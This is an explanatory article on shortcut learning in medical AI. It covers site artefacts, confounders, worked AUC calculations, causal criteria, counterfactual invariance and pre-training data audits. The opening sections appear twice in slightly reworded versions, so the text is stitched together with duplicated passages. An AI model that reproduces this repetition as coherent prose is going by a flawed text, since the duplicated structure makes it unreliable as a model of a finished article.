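# Shortcut learning in AI systems trained on local data, and how to test for it

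## What shortcut learning is and why local data invites it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches the right answer from a cue other than the one its developers intended. For example, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays may respond to traces of the hospital that took the image, because some hospitals treat far more pneumonia than others. Such a model scores well on new images from the same hospitals but often poorly on images from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The problem is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to involuntary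 movements of the person asking.

Geirhos and colleagues found examples of shortcut learning in image recognition, language models, game-playing programs and hiring software. Most of the evidence on shortcuts that come from where the data was collected is medical.

### The basic terms

Each X-ray used to train the pneumonia model has a *label*, pneumonia or no pneumonia, which the model has to reproduce. The *intended signal* is the feature of the case that developers want the model to use, such as an opacity (a pale patch) in the lung. A *site* is any source of data with its own equipment and practices, such as a hospital, ward, laboratory, scanner or recording room. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, also distinguish sites by time, so one hospital in two different years can be two sites. *Site artefacts* are the traces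 that a site's equipment and practices leave in its data. A site artefact is a *shortcut* once it predicts the label in the training data and the model relies on it.

A *confounder* is a variable associated with both the input and the label, so it can create a misleading link between them. Age is a confounder in voice tests for Parkinson disease because voices change with age and most patients are old. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) found that age alone separated patients from controls about as well as a large neural network given the recordings did.

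The usual score for such models is the *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.0. An *internal test* uses unseen cases from the sites that supplied the training data, while an *external test* uses cases from other sites.

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and computes the prediction from that list. If a second, simpler model can predict the hospital from those numbers, the network *encodes* the hospital. *Reliance* is a stronger claim, that the network's output changes when the hospital's trace changes and the rest of the input stays the same. A network can encode the hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis, so *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures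 the encoding of an attribute separately from its use as a shortcut. Encoding still matters because many developers now build on representations trained by others. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a shortcut in one of those representations can spread to every task that uses it.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than random guessing once the layout no longer matched the category, because it had learned to classify the pictures by location.

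At least three rules fit those training pictures. One uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also pass a test on new pictures with the same layout, which is the kind of test developers usually run. They shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so any link between a cue and the label in the training part also appears in the test part, however large the test set is. A rule that counts pixels would fail a test with shapes of random size, but somebody would have to change the data on purpose to create that test.

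Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned patterns that occur in its training cases by chance. Those patterns are missing from the held-back cases, so testing on a random split exposes the problem. A shortcut is a real regularity of the whole data set, so a model that relies on it also performs well on the held-back cases.

Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the correct rule, either. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In medicine, the boundary between intended solutions and shortcuts is disputed because, as Lasko and colleagues point out, radiologists and pathologists also use the circumstances of a case. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule for interpreting good scores from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned against crediting animals with higher faculties when lower ones would explain the behaviour.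 Their version is that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result.

### Why training favours the easy cue

The star-and-moon network learned locations even though the shapes were visible. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. An ordinary loss doesn't measure why a prediction is correct, so a correct prediction based on the wrong cue reduces the loss as much as the same prediction based on the right one.

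According to Geirhos and colleagues, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The most common loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. Stochastic gradient descent, the most common adjustment procedure, also tends to favour simple functions. Architecture can rule out a particular shortcut. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in the toy case, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

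Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics and conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available. I would not rely on the "always", because their argument has no measure of how easy a solution is other than whether networks end up learning it. They also concede that strong claims about training method and architecture hold only for simple cases.

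## What shortcut learning is and why local data invites it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches the right answer from a cue its developers did not intend it to use. For example, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays may respond to traces of the hospital that took the image, because some hospitals treat far more pneumonia than others. Such a model scores well on new images from the same hospitals but often poorly on images from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The problem is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary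 movements of the person asking the questions.

Geirhos and colleagues found examples in image recognition, language models, game-playing programs and hiring software. Most of the evidence on shortcuts that come from where the data was collected is medical.

### The basic terms

Developers train the pneumonia model on X-rays that each have a *label*, the answer the model has to reproduce, which is either pneumonia or no pneumonia. The *intended signal* is the feature they want the model to use, such as an opacity (a pale patch) in the lung. A *site* is any source of data with its own equipment and habits, such as a hospital, ward, laboratory, scanner or recording room. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) also distinguish sites by time, so one hospital in two different years can be two sites. *Site artefacts* are the traces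 that a site's equipment and habits leave in its data. A site artefact is a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data and the model relies on it.

A *confounder* is a variable associated with both the input and the label, so it can create a misleading link between them. Age is a confounder in voice tests for Parkinson disease because voices change with age and most patients are old. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) found that age alone separated patients from controls about as well as a large neural network did using the recordings.

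A common score for such models is the *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. An *internal test* measures the score on unseen cases from the sites that supplied the training data, while an *external test* uses cases from other sites.

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and computes its prediction from that list. If a second, simpler model can predict the hospital from those numbers, the network has an *encoding* of the hospital. *Reliance* is stronger, and means that the network's output changes when the hospital's trace changes and the rest of the input stays the same. A network can encode the hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis, so *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut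 testing* treats the encoding of an attribute and its use as a shortcut as separate quantities. Encoding still matters because many developers now build on representations trained by others, and a shortcut in one of those can spread to many later tasks, according to *SHORTKIT-ML*.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

In a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these locations, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the layout no longer matched the category.

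At least three rules fit those training pictures. One goes by shape, one by location, and one by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also pass a test on new pictures with the same layout. Developers usually run this kind of test, in which they shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so any link between a cue and the label in the training part reappears in the test part, however big the test set is. Pixel counting would fail a test with shapes of random size, but somebody would have to change the data on purpose to create that test.

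The same reasoning distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned patterns that occur by chance in its training cases. A random split exposes these patterns because they are missing from the held-back cases. It does not expose a shortcut, which is a real regularity of the whole data set and so appears in the held-back cases too.

Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the correct rule, either. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In medicine, the boundary between a shortcut and a legitimate cue is disputed because radiologists and pathologists also use the circumstances of a case, as Lasko and colleagues point out. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned against crediting animals with higher faculties when lower ones would explain the behaviour. In their version, nobody should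 credit a model with a high-level ability for a good score that a shortcut would explain.

### Why training favours the easy cue

The star-and-moon network learned to use location even though the shapes were visible. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. An ordinary loss doesn't measure why a prediction is correct, so for a given correct prediction, the loss is the same whether the network used the right cue or the wrong one.

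According to Geirhos and colleagues, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The most common loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. The most common adjustment procedure, stochastic gradient descent, also tends to produce simple functions. Architecture can rule out a particular shortcut. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in the toy case, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

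Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics and conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available. "Always" is too strong, because their argument gives no measure of "easy" apart from what networks end up learning, and they concede that strong claims about how training method and architecture interact hold only for simple cases. A weaker claim is enough to explain the risk in hospital data. A scanner leaves much the same trace in every image it takes, while early pneumonia looks different from one patient to the next, so training is likely to settle on the scanner's trace at least some of the time. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) call it trivial to create surprisingly accurate models in this way whose predictions lack all face validity, meaning that they make no sense on inspection. Adding more cases from the same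 places doesn't solve the problem, because those cases contain the same artefacts.

### The two conditions that make a site artefact useful

A site artefact helps a model predict the label only if the label's frequency differs between sites and the model can recognise the site from the input. If every hospital had the same share of ill patients, for example, knowing the hospital would not help predict who is ill.

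Medicine meets the first condition almost by default. Lasko and colleagues note that the prevalence of a disease can vary drastically between sites because of differences in diet, genetics, exposures and local practice. Researchers can widen the gap further by assembling a data set in which, for instance, most positive cases come from one source and most negative cases from another. In the voice recordings that Shukla and colleagues examined, all 62 Canadian participants in the Parkinson analysis were patients, so any audible trace of a Canadian clinic would have identified a patient. A wider gap makes the artefact a better predictor of the label within that data set. When Zech and colleagues (2018) varied prevalence at two hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, internal performance rose with the imbalance but external performance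 did not.

As for the second condition, equipment is the obvious source of traces. On pathology slides, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol as causes of differences between medical centres. Human habits leave traces as well:

- **Recording conventions.** Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, describe a skin-lesion model that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. In the training photographs, rulers went with cancer.
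- **Documentation habits.** Clinicians order many tests because they suspect an abnormal value. The presence of a result in the record is then informative before anyone reads the number, and Lasko and colleagues add that the choice of what to measure, and when, varies with the site.
- **Coding practices.** Two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still file equivalent tests under different codes. In pooled records the choice of code can then give away the hospital.

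*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network trained to identify which of four public chest X-ray collections an image came from, and reports "strong, easily learnable site-specific signatures". In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested a range of architectures on the same task and collections. The collections also differ in their patients, so success alone does not show that differences in equipment make them distinguishable.

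In pathology, *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pre-trained on non-medical images predicted a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network with the same structure, trained to classify cancer types on images from the same archive, predicted it with more than 86% accuracy. Training to classify cancer had made the institution easier to identify, though some of the gain may come from familiarity with such slides.

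The result has held for newer systems called foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted by developers to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) found that every pathology foundation model it evaluated strongly represented the medical centre, and that the centre was easier to predict than the cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models, and cites a later comparison in which none of 20 models was fully robust.

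These figures show that the models encode which centre an image came from. De Jong and colleagues came closer to showing reliance on that information when they examined the errors of cancer classifiers built on the models. They found that the errors were not random and traced them to images of other cancer types from the same centre.

### A worked example

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each. At Hospital A, 30% of patients are ill, and at Hospital B, 2% are. A model identifies only the hospital, which it does perfectly, and labels everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy.

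| | Ill | Healthy | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | ill |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | healthy |
| Total | 320 | 1,680 | |

The model finds 300 of the 320 ill patients, a share of 0.9375, and clears 980 of the 1,680 healthy ones, a share of 0.5833. For a model with only two possible outputs, the AUC is the average of those shares:

AUC = (0.9375 + 0.5833) / 2 = 0.76

The definition of AUC gives the same number. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. In 54.7% of such pairs, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 42.7%, both come from the same hospital and tie, because the model uses no information about the patient except the hospital. The AUC is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2, or 0.76.

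If we shuffle the 2,000 patients and hold back half as a test set, that half will again have about 30% ill at A and 2% at B. The AUC on the internal test is therefore about 0.76, which appears to confirm the model. At a third hospital, all patients share one site, so the model gives them all the same output, every pair ties, and the AUC is 0.5. Testing on Hospital A alone would also give 0.5.

For two hospitals of equal size, with shares p1 and p2 of ill patients (p1 the larger), the general formula is:

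AUC = 1/2 + (p1 − p2) / (2 (p1 + p2)(2 − p1 − p2))

The advantage over chance disappears when both hospitals have the same share of ill patients. With shares of 20% and 12% instead of 30% and 2%, the total number of ill patients is still 320, but the AUC drops to 0.57. With the original shares, a model that identifies the correct hospital for only 90% of patients, and errs equally often on the ill and the healthy, still reaches an AUC of 0.71.

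Something similar has happened with real data. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* used brain scans from several sites, some with mostly patients and others with mostly controls. The paper compared its MRI models with a *site-only baseline*, which predicts the diagnosis from the site alone. For ADHD, the baseline reached 66.0% accuracy and the MRI model 67.4%. For autism, the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%. The paper calls the MRI accuracies "much higher", which is fair for autism but hard to accept for ADHD. The 67.4% is therefore weak evidence of a signal in the brain, though the comparison doesn't prove that the ADHD model relied on the site.

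### How often developers check

External testing is the most familiar safeguard, but for a long time few studies did it. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for diagnostic imaging, 6% of which included an external test. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of 705 studies. The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so the higher figure does not show that external testing has become more common.

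Checks aimed at a particular shortcut seem rarer still. Shukla and colleagues found that only 7 of 13 published studies on detecting Parkinson disease from the voice reported the ages of both patients and controls, and none reported how well age and sex alone would have predicted the disease. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a scoping review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, makes the broadest claim about medical imaging. It covers 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, 37 of them in detail, and concludes that the majority of current machine-learning studies in the field neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. The review set out to map methods for finding and reducing the effect and did not sample the field at random, so "majority" is better read as an informed judgement than as a measured rate.

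## Telling a shortcut from a true signal

Before testing a model for shortcuts, a tester has to decide which cues the model may use. The tester cannot decide this from the data alone, because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. Attribution methods highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction, but according to *Feature salience* (2026), they cannot distinguish a feature that causes a disease, or results from it, from one that merely accompanies it. People who know the subject therefore have to decide. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) also leaves it to the analyst to judge which links are spurious, meaning misleading. In its example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and whether the model may use the film's genre depends on what the prediction is for.

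Researchers have no agreed definition that separates shortcuts from true signals. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts definitions based on performance, like the one from Geirhos and colleagues, with causal ones. Under a causal definition, a feature is a shortcut if its link with the label is not causal and therefore becomes unreliable when the process that produces the data changes.

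The intended use matters more than the choice of definition. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of the condition often show one. A model could reasonably use the tubes to count past cases in a hospital's archive, but not to find new cases in an emergency department, where patients have no tube yet. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* warns that a model that relies on tubes might label these patients healthy. A tester therefore needs to know where staff will use the model, who will read its output, and what that person will already know about the patient.

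### How a cue gets into the data

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. For pneumonia on a chest X-ray, three paths matter:

- illness → lungs → image. The infection fills part of the lung with fluid, which appears as an opacity.
- site → image. The scanner, its software and the technicians' markers alter the image in the same way for ill and healthy patients.
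- illness → staff decision → image. A very sick patient cannot travel to the radiology department, so staff bring a portable scanner to the bed, and that scanner leaves its own traces.

The path from the site carries information about illness only if something else links the site to illness. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is confounding, as when a hospital serves an older district and older people get pneumonia more often. The other is selection, where the rule for including cases in the data creates the link. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesions. Doctors take a tissue sample only from lesions that look suspicious, so a data set with laboratory-confirmed labels leaves out most harmless moles. If one clinic takes samples more readily than another, the share of cancers in their data will differ even if their patients are alike.

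The path through staff decisions causes the most disagreement because it begins with the illness. A cue on this path, such as the portable scanner or the time a doctor orders a blood test, contains real information about the patient, but a member of staff already had that information.

Staff can influence the label as well as the input. To find out how, Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. An edit would change a radiologist's hand-drawn outline of a tumour, so the image causes that label. But it would not change a laboratory result from a tissue sample, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests. A model trained on such labels has to predict something partly missing from the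 image, so any trace of the patient's circumstances becomes more useful to it.

### Four criteria

Once the paths are clear, a tester can judge a cue by four criteria, each of which predicts something observable.

1. **It transfers.** The cue's link to the label holds at other sites. A model that relies on the cue should then score about as well at a new hospital as at the old one.
2. **It follows the illness.** The cue changes when the illness changes and stays the same when only the recording changes. Two scanners used on one patient on the same day should lead to nearly the same output, while images from before and after recovery should not.
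3. **It adds information.** The cue tells the users something they do not already know. Among patients whom a doctor considers equally likely to be ill, the model should still rank the ill above the healthy.
4. **It survives a change in practice.** If the hospital buys new scanners, or changes the rule for who gets a scan, the model's performance should stay about the same.

The table applies these criteria to three cues.

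| | Laterality marker | Portable scanner | Age, for acne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | no | often | mostly |
| Follows the illness | no | partly | no |
| Adds information | no | rarely | not by itself |
| Survives a change in practice | no | no | yes |

A *laterality marker* is a metal token that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to show the left or right side. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the marker strongly influenced a network trained to recognise the hospital. It is an artefact by every criterion, because its appearance often differs between hospitals, replacing it changes nothing in the lungs, and the doctor already knows which hospital this is. Cropping it out would not solve the problem, though. When the study divided images from one hospital into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify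 the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The criteria give different answers for the portable scanner. Its trace is a proxy for severity, and since many hospitals scan their sickest patients in bed, the link to pneumonia may well hold elsewhere. According to the same study, models that exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. A model that relies on the scanner could therefore pass an external test, even though the doctor who ordered the bedside scan already knows how sick the patient is. The link would weaken if the hospital started scanning stable patients in bed, for example to keep infectious people out of the radiology department. The trace also follows the illness only partly. It appears when a patient deteriorates, but disappears if staff take the same patient to a fixed scanner, even though the lungs haven't changed. The trace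 is a shortcut for a model meant to find pneumonia in the image, but using it could be more justified in a model meant to predict how many intensive care beds a hospital will need.

Age is different because it is a real risk factor. In the skin-disease data used by *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, and a dermatologist would take that into account too. But age doesn't follow the illness, because developing acne doesn't change a person's age. The criterion therefore works for effects of an illness, such as an opacity, but wrongly rejects causes and risk factors. *Feature salience* counts both causes and effects as genuine, since a genetic mutation can raise the risk of a disease and a disease can alter the anatomy.

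A model can still give age too much weight and the skin too little, and so miss obvious acne in a 50-year-old, an error the shortcut-testing study calls stereotyping. The study's model was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the study found no clear sign that the model's encoding of age caused this. It suggests other possible causes, including poorer labels and differences in how a condition looks across groups. Unequal results by age therefore justify investigation but do not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Removing all information about age may make the diagnosis worse, so the study reserves the term "shortcut" for an effect of age that harms fairness without considerably improving performance.

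Age also shows why the third criterion needs care. A dermatologist already knows the patient's age, so age alone adds nothing, but a model may still need it to interpret what is on the skin. If the model lowers its score because the patient is 50, the dermatologist may then lower the estimate again for the same reason. Users can avoid counting age twice only if somebody tells them that the score already includes it.

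### Should the output be independent of the site?

One position holds that a sound model should give the same patient the same output at any site. Veitch and colleagues provide a precise version of this requirement. Let *Z* be something that should not matter, such as the make of scanner, and let *X(z)* be the image that a patient would have produced if the scanner had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to the scanner if

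f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all scanners z and z′.

Most data sets contain only one image of each patient at a given moment, so a tester usually cannot check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the direction of cause:

- If the illness causes the image, the model's scores for ill patients must have the same distribution on every scanner, and so must its scores for healthy patients. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where *Y* is the label and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".
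- If the image causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the scanner, the scores of all patients together must have the same distribution on every scanner, or f(X) ⊥ Z.

A tester who checks for the wrong pattern can reject a good model. Suppose 30% of patients are ill at one hospital and 2% at another. A perfect detector flags exactly those shares, so its scores across all patients differ between the hospitals even though it doesn't use the hospital at all. To judge it correctly, the tester has to compare the hospitals separately for ill patients and for healthy ones. Using the wrong pattern in training can also do harm. When Veitch and colleagues penalised a text model for departing from the wrong pattern, the model became more sensitive to the changes it was supposed to ignore. Even a model that shows the right pattern may not be invariant for each individual patient.

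Invariance protects a model when a misleading link changes. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best invariant model for the training data is also the best invariant model for new data in which only the misleading link differs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on a selection of X-rays, 95% of which showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. An ordinary network, without this protection, reached an AUC of 0.79 on the standard test set. When they reversed the link between sex and effusion in the test images, its AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

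Showing the network the rare combinations more often during training raised those scores to 0.88 and 0.84. Adding a penalty that separated information about sex from information about effusion raised the second score only to 0.85. Weakening the shortcut therefore did not lower performance on the standard test set. However, that set lacked the extreme imbalance of the training data, and few natural data sets would have a link as strong as 95%.

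Invariance can also delete real clinical information. Suppose one scanner shows faint opacities and an older one does not. A strictly invariant model has to give a patient the same score on both, so it must ignore faint opacities even in images that show them clearly. More generally, Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their invariant model excludes any part of the input that *Z* influences, "even when this information is useful in every domain".

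Hospitals may also differ in how severe their cases are. If one hospital receives worse cases of pneumonia, its ill patients have larger opacities, and a good detector will give them higher scores. A penalty that forces the scores of ill patients to match across hospitals would train the model to ignore the size of the opacity. Veitch and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their method, which discards more information than necessary when a common cause links *Z* to the legitimate part of the input.

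These objections are strongest against requiring invariance to a whole hospital, which combines equipment, patients and treatments. Veitch and colleagues do not require this, and they say that a prediction of review quality need not be invariant to the website that published the review. A tester does better to require invariance to particular artefacts, such as the marker or the scanner's colour scheme, and to consider separately anything that also reflects the patient.

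### May a model exploit its own hospital's habits?

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, defend nearly the opposite position. They imagine that Hospital A builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model works well on later patients and helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts it and gets poor results, because only A has a programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to stop using the model, since it has passed a test on new patients there and its failure at B doesn't make its predictions at A any worse.

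Futoma and colleagues argue that information about local practice is often highly predictive because much of what happens to patients depends on local decisions. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is largely predicting who will have treatment withdrawn. A developer who insists on rules that work everywhere may end up with a mediocre model at every hospital. Their minimum requirement is therefore only that a model keep working on future patients at its own site. They make an exception for research into the disease itself, such as a search for biomarkers, where the technology used to take a measurement should not affect the result.

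The hospitals in this argument are hypothetical, but later evidence offers some support. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that simpler models trained only on local data often outperformed complex models trained elsewhere in a study of intensive care outcomes. This is a good reason to train locally, but weaker evidence for exploiting local habits, since local data also match the hospital's patients and equipment. The models also differed in complexity as well as in where their data came from, and the study found that simpler models transferred better between hospitals anyway.

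The most serious practical objection is that a hospital changes over time. Futoma and colleagues themselves note that outcomes improved when intensive care units began to ventilate patients with smaller volumes of air, which affects any model built on earlier patients. Hospitals also replace their record systems. Futoma and colleagues say that if Hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, staff should know to update the model. But staff can know this only if somebody has found out that the model depends on the programme. Identifying local regularities therefore matters more when a model is allowed to use them, and Futoma and colleagues accordingly ask for an understanding of "how, when, and why" a model works.

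Images can also differ between departments of the same hospital. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that a network told the two departments' images apart with 100% accuracy, and that pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers didn't notice that the images differed in colour scheme and text until they looked through them afterwards.

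In this case the shortcut would have helped little. The wards supplied 93% of the images, so a model that recognised only the department would have had an AUC of about 0.51. The shortcut would help more in a hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients. Testing on later patients from the same hospital would not expose it as long as the scanners were still divided that way, so the study recommends external testing even for a model that will run at only one hospital.

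A local pattern can be unsafe to use even when clinical practice is stable. Futoma and colleagues cite a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because they received more intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict deaths correctly as long as the extra care continued. But if doctors sent patients with asthma home because of their low risk scores, they would withdraw the care that had kept the risk low. The hospital's past records alone could not reveal this danger, however many patients they covered, because the patients with asthma in those records had received the extra care.

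## Auditing the data before training

Before anyone trains a diagnostic model, a tester can check which site artefacts meet both conditions for a useful shortcut, predicting the label and being recognisable in the input. This produces a short list of cues to test in the finished model. The audit has five steps:

1. List every recorded attribute of the data's origin, such as the scanner or the ward.
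2. Measure how well each attribute predicts the label.
3. Measure how well a model can predict each attribute from the input.
4. Rank the attributes by both measures.
5. Decide which attributes to test in the trained model.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned these steps into a formal method. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) called the quantity in the second step *utility* and the one in the third *detectability*, and tested the method on images of skin lesions. In 2026, Drenkow and colleagues extended the method to text and tables as G-AUDIT, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. For these data, the third step could mean predicting the ward from clinical notes or laboratory values.

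### Listing the attributes

The obvious attributes are the hospital, department, device, device settings and date, but file properties belong on the list too. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) examined six public collections of mammograms (breast X-rays), mostly using information that should have no bearing on cancer. They gave a simple classifier only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image from KAU-BCMD, a Saudi collection. The classifier separated normal mammograms from suspicious ones with an AUC of 1.00 in their own copy and 0.979 on average in a public copy. No image size occurred in both groups.

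Resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels did not solve the problem. In the public copy, four simple texture measures, including sharpness, still gave an AUC of 0.847. Toufah and colleagues found the flaw while preparing to compare quantum and classical models on clinical breast images. They expect that every model would have scored close to 1.0 on their copy without the check.

An audit can easily overlook an attribute. In CMMD, a Chinese collection, patients have identifiers such as D1-0001, and the prefix alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.775. Toufah and colleagues therefore kept only the patients with the prefix D1. This subset passed the checks on image size and texture, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.58. They tested the serial number only after these checks, and it predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993. Whoever numbered the patients probably put most malignant and benign cases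 in separate blocks.

An image model never receives the serial number, but if the equipment or export settings changed along with the numbering, that change may have left a trace in the pixels that the model could use. The tester would have to look for that trace in the third step.

### How well an attribute predicts the label

The simplest way to measure the utility of site as a shortcut is a baseline that predicts the label from site alone, like the one in *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*. Such a baseline can score highly, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

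Toufah and colleagues decided to stop and investigate any data set in which an attribute of this kind predicted the label with an AUC above 0.60. In their checks that scored near 0.5, the standard deviation across random splits of the data was at most about 0.02, so 0.60 was well outside the noise. A very small data set would need a higher threshold.

Results near the threshold are harder to judge. In CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms, image size predicted malignancy with an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 random splits. On the collection's official splits, which treat masses and calcifications separately, the AUC was below 0.60. Toufah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the average only after seeing the results. Testers should therefore choose both the statistic and the threshold in advance.

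Pavlak and colleagues measure utility by *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone knows the attribute, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the earlier example of two equally large hospitals, where 30% and 2% of patients were ill, H(Y) is 0.634 bits and H(Y | A) is 0.511 bits. Knowing the hospital therefore removes 0.123 bits, or 19%, of the uncertainty. If 20% and 12% of patients were ill instead, it would remove only 0.009 bits.

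Raw mutual information can exaggerate the utility of an attribute with many categories. If every patient had a different serial number, the number would appear to determine the label completely. Pavlak and colleagues therefore adjust the measure for chance agreement. Even then, high utility doesn't prove that the data are flawed. Toufah and colleagues treat a link between age and the label as context and never stop because of it, since the link may be a property of the patients.

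### How well the input reveals the attribute

A tester measures detectability by training a model to predict the attribute from the input. If the attribute is the site, the model is called a *site classifier* and is trained like a diagnostic model, with the site as the label instead of the diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues typically divide the data into three parts and train on two at a time, so that every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. Such models can be extremely accurate. In a study of hip X-rays cited by Toufah and colleagues, a model identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00.

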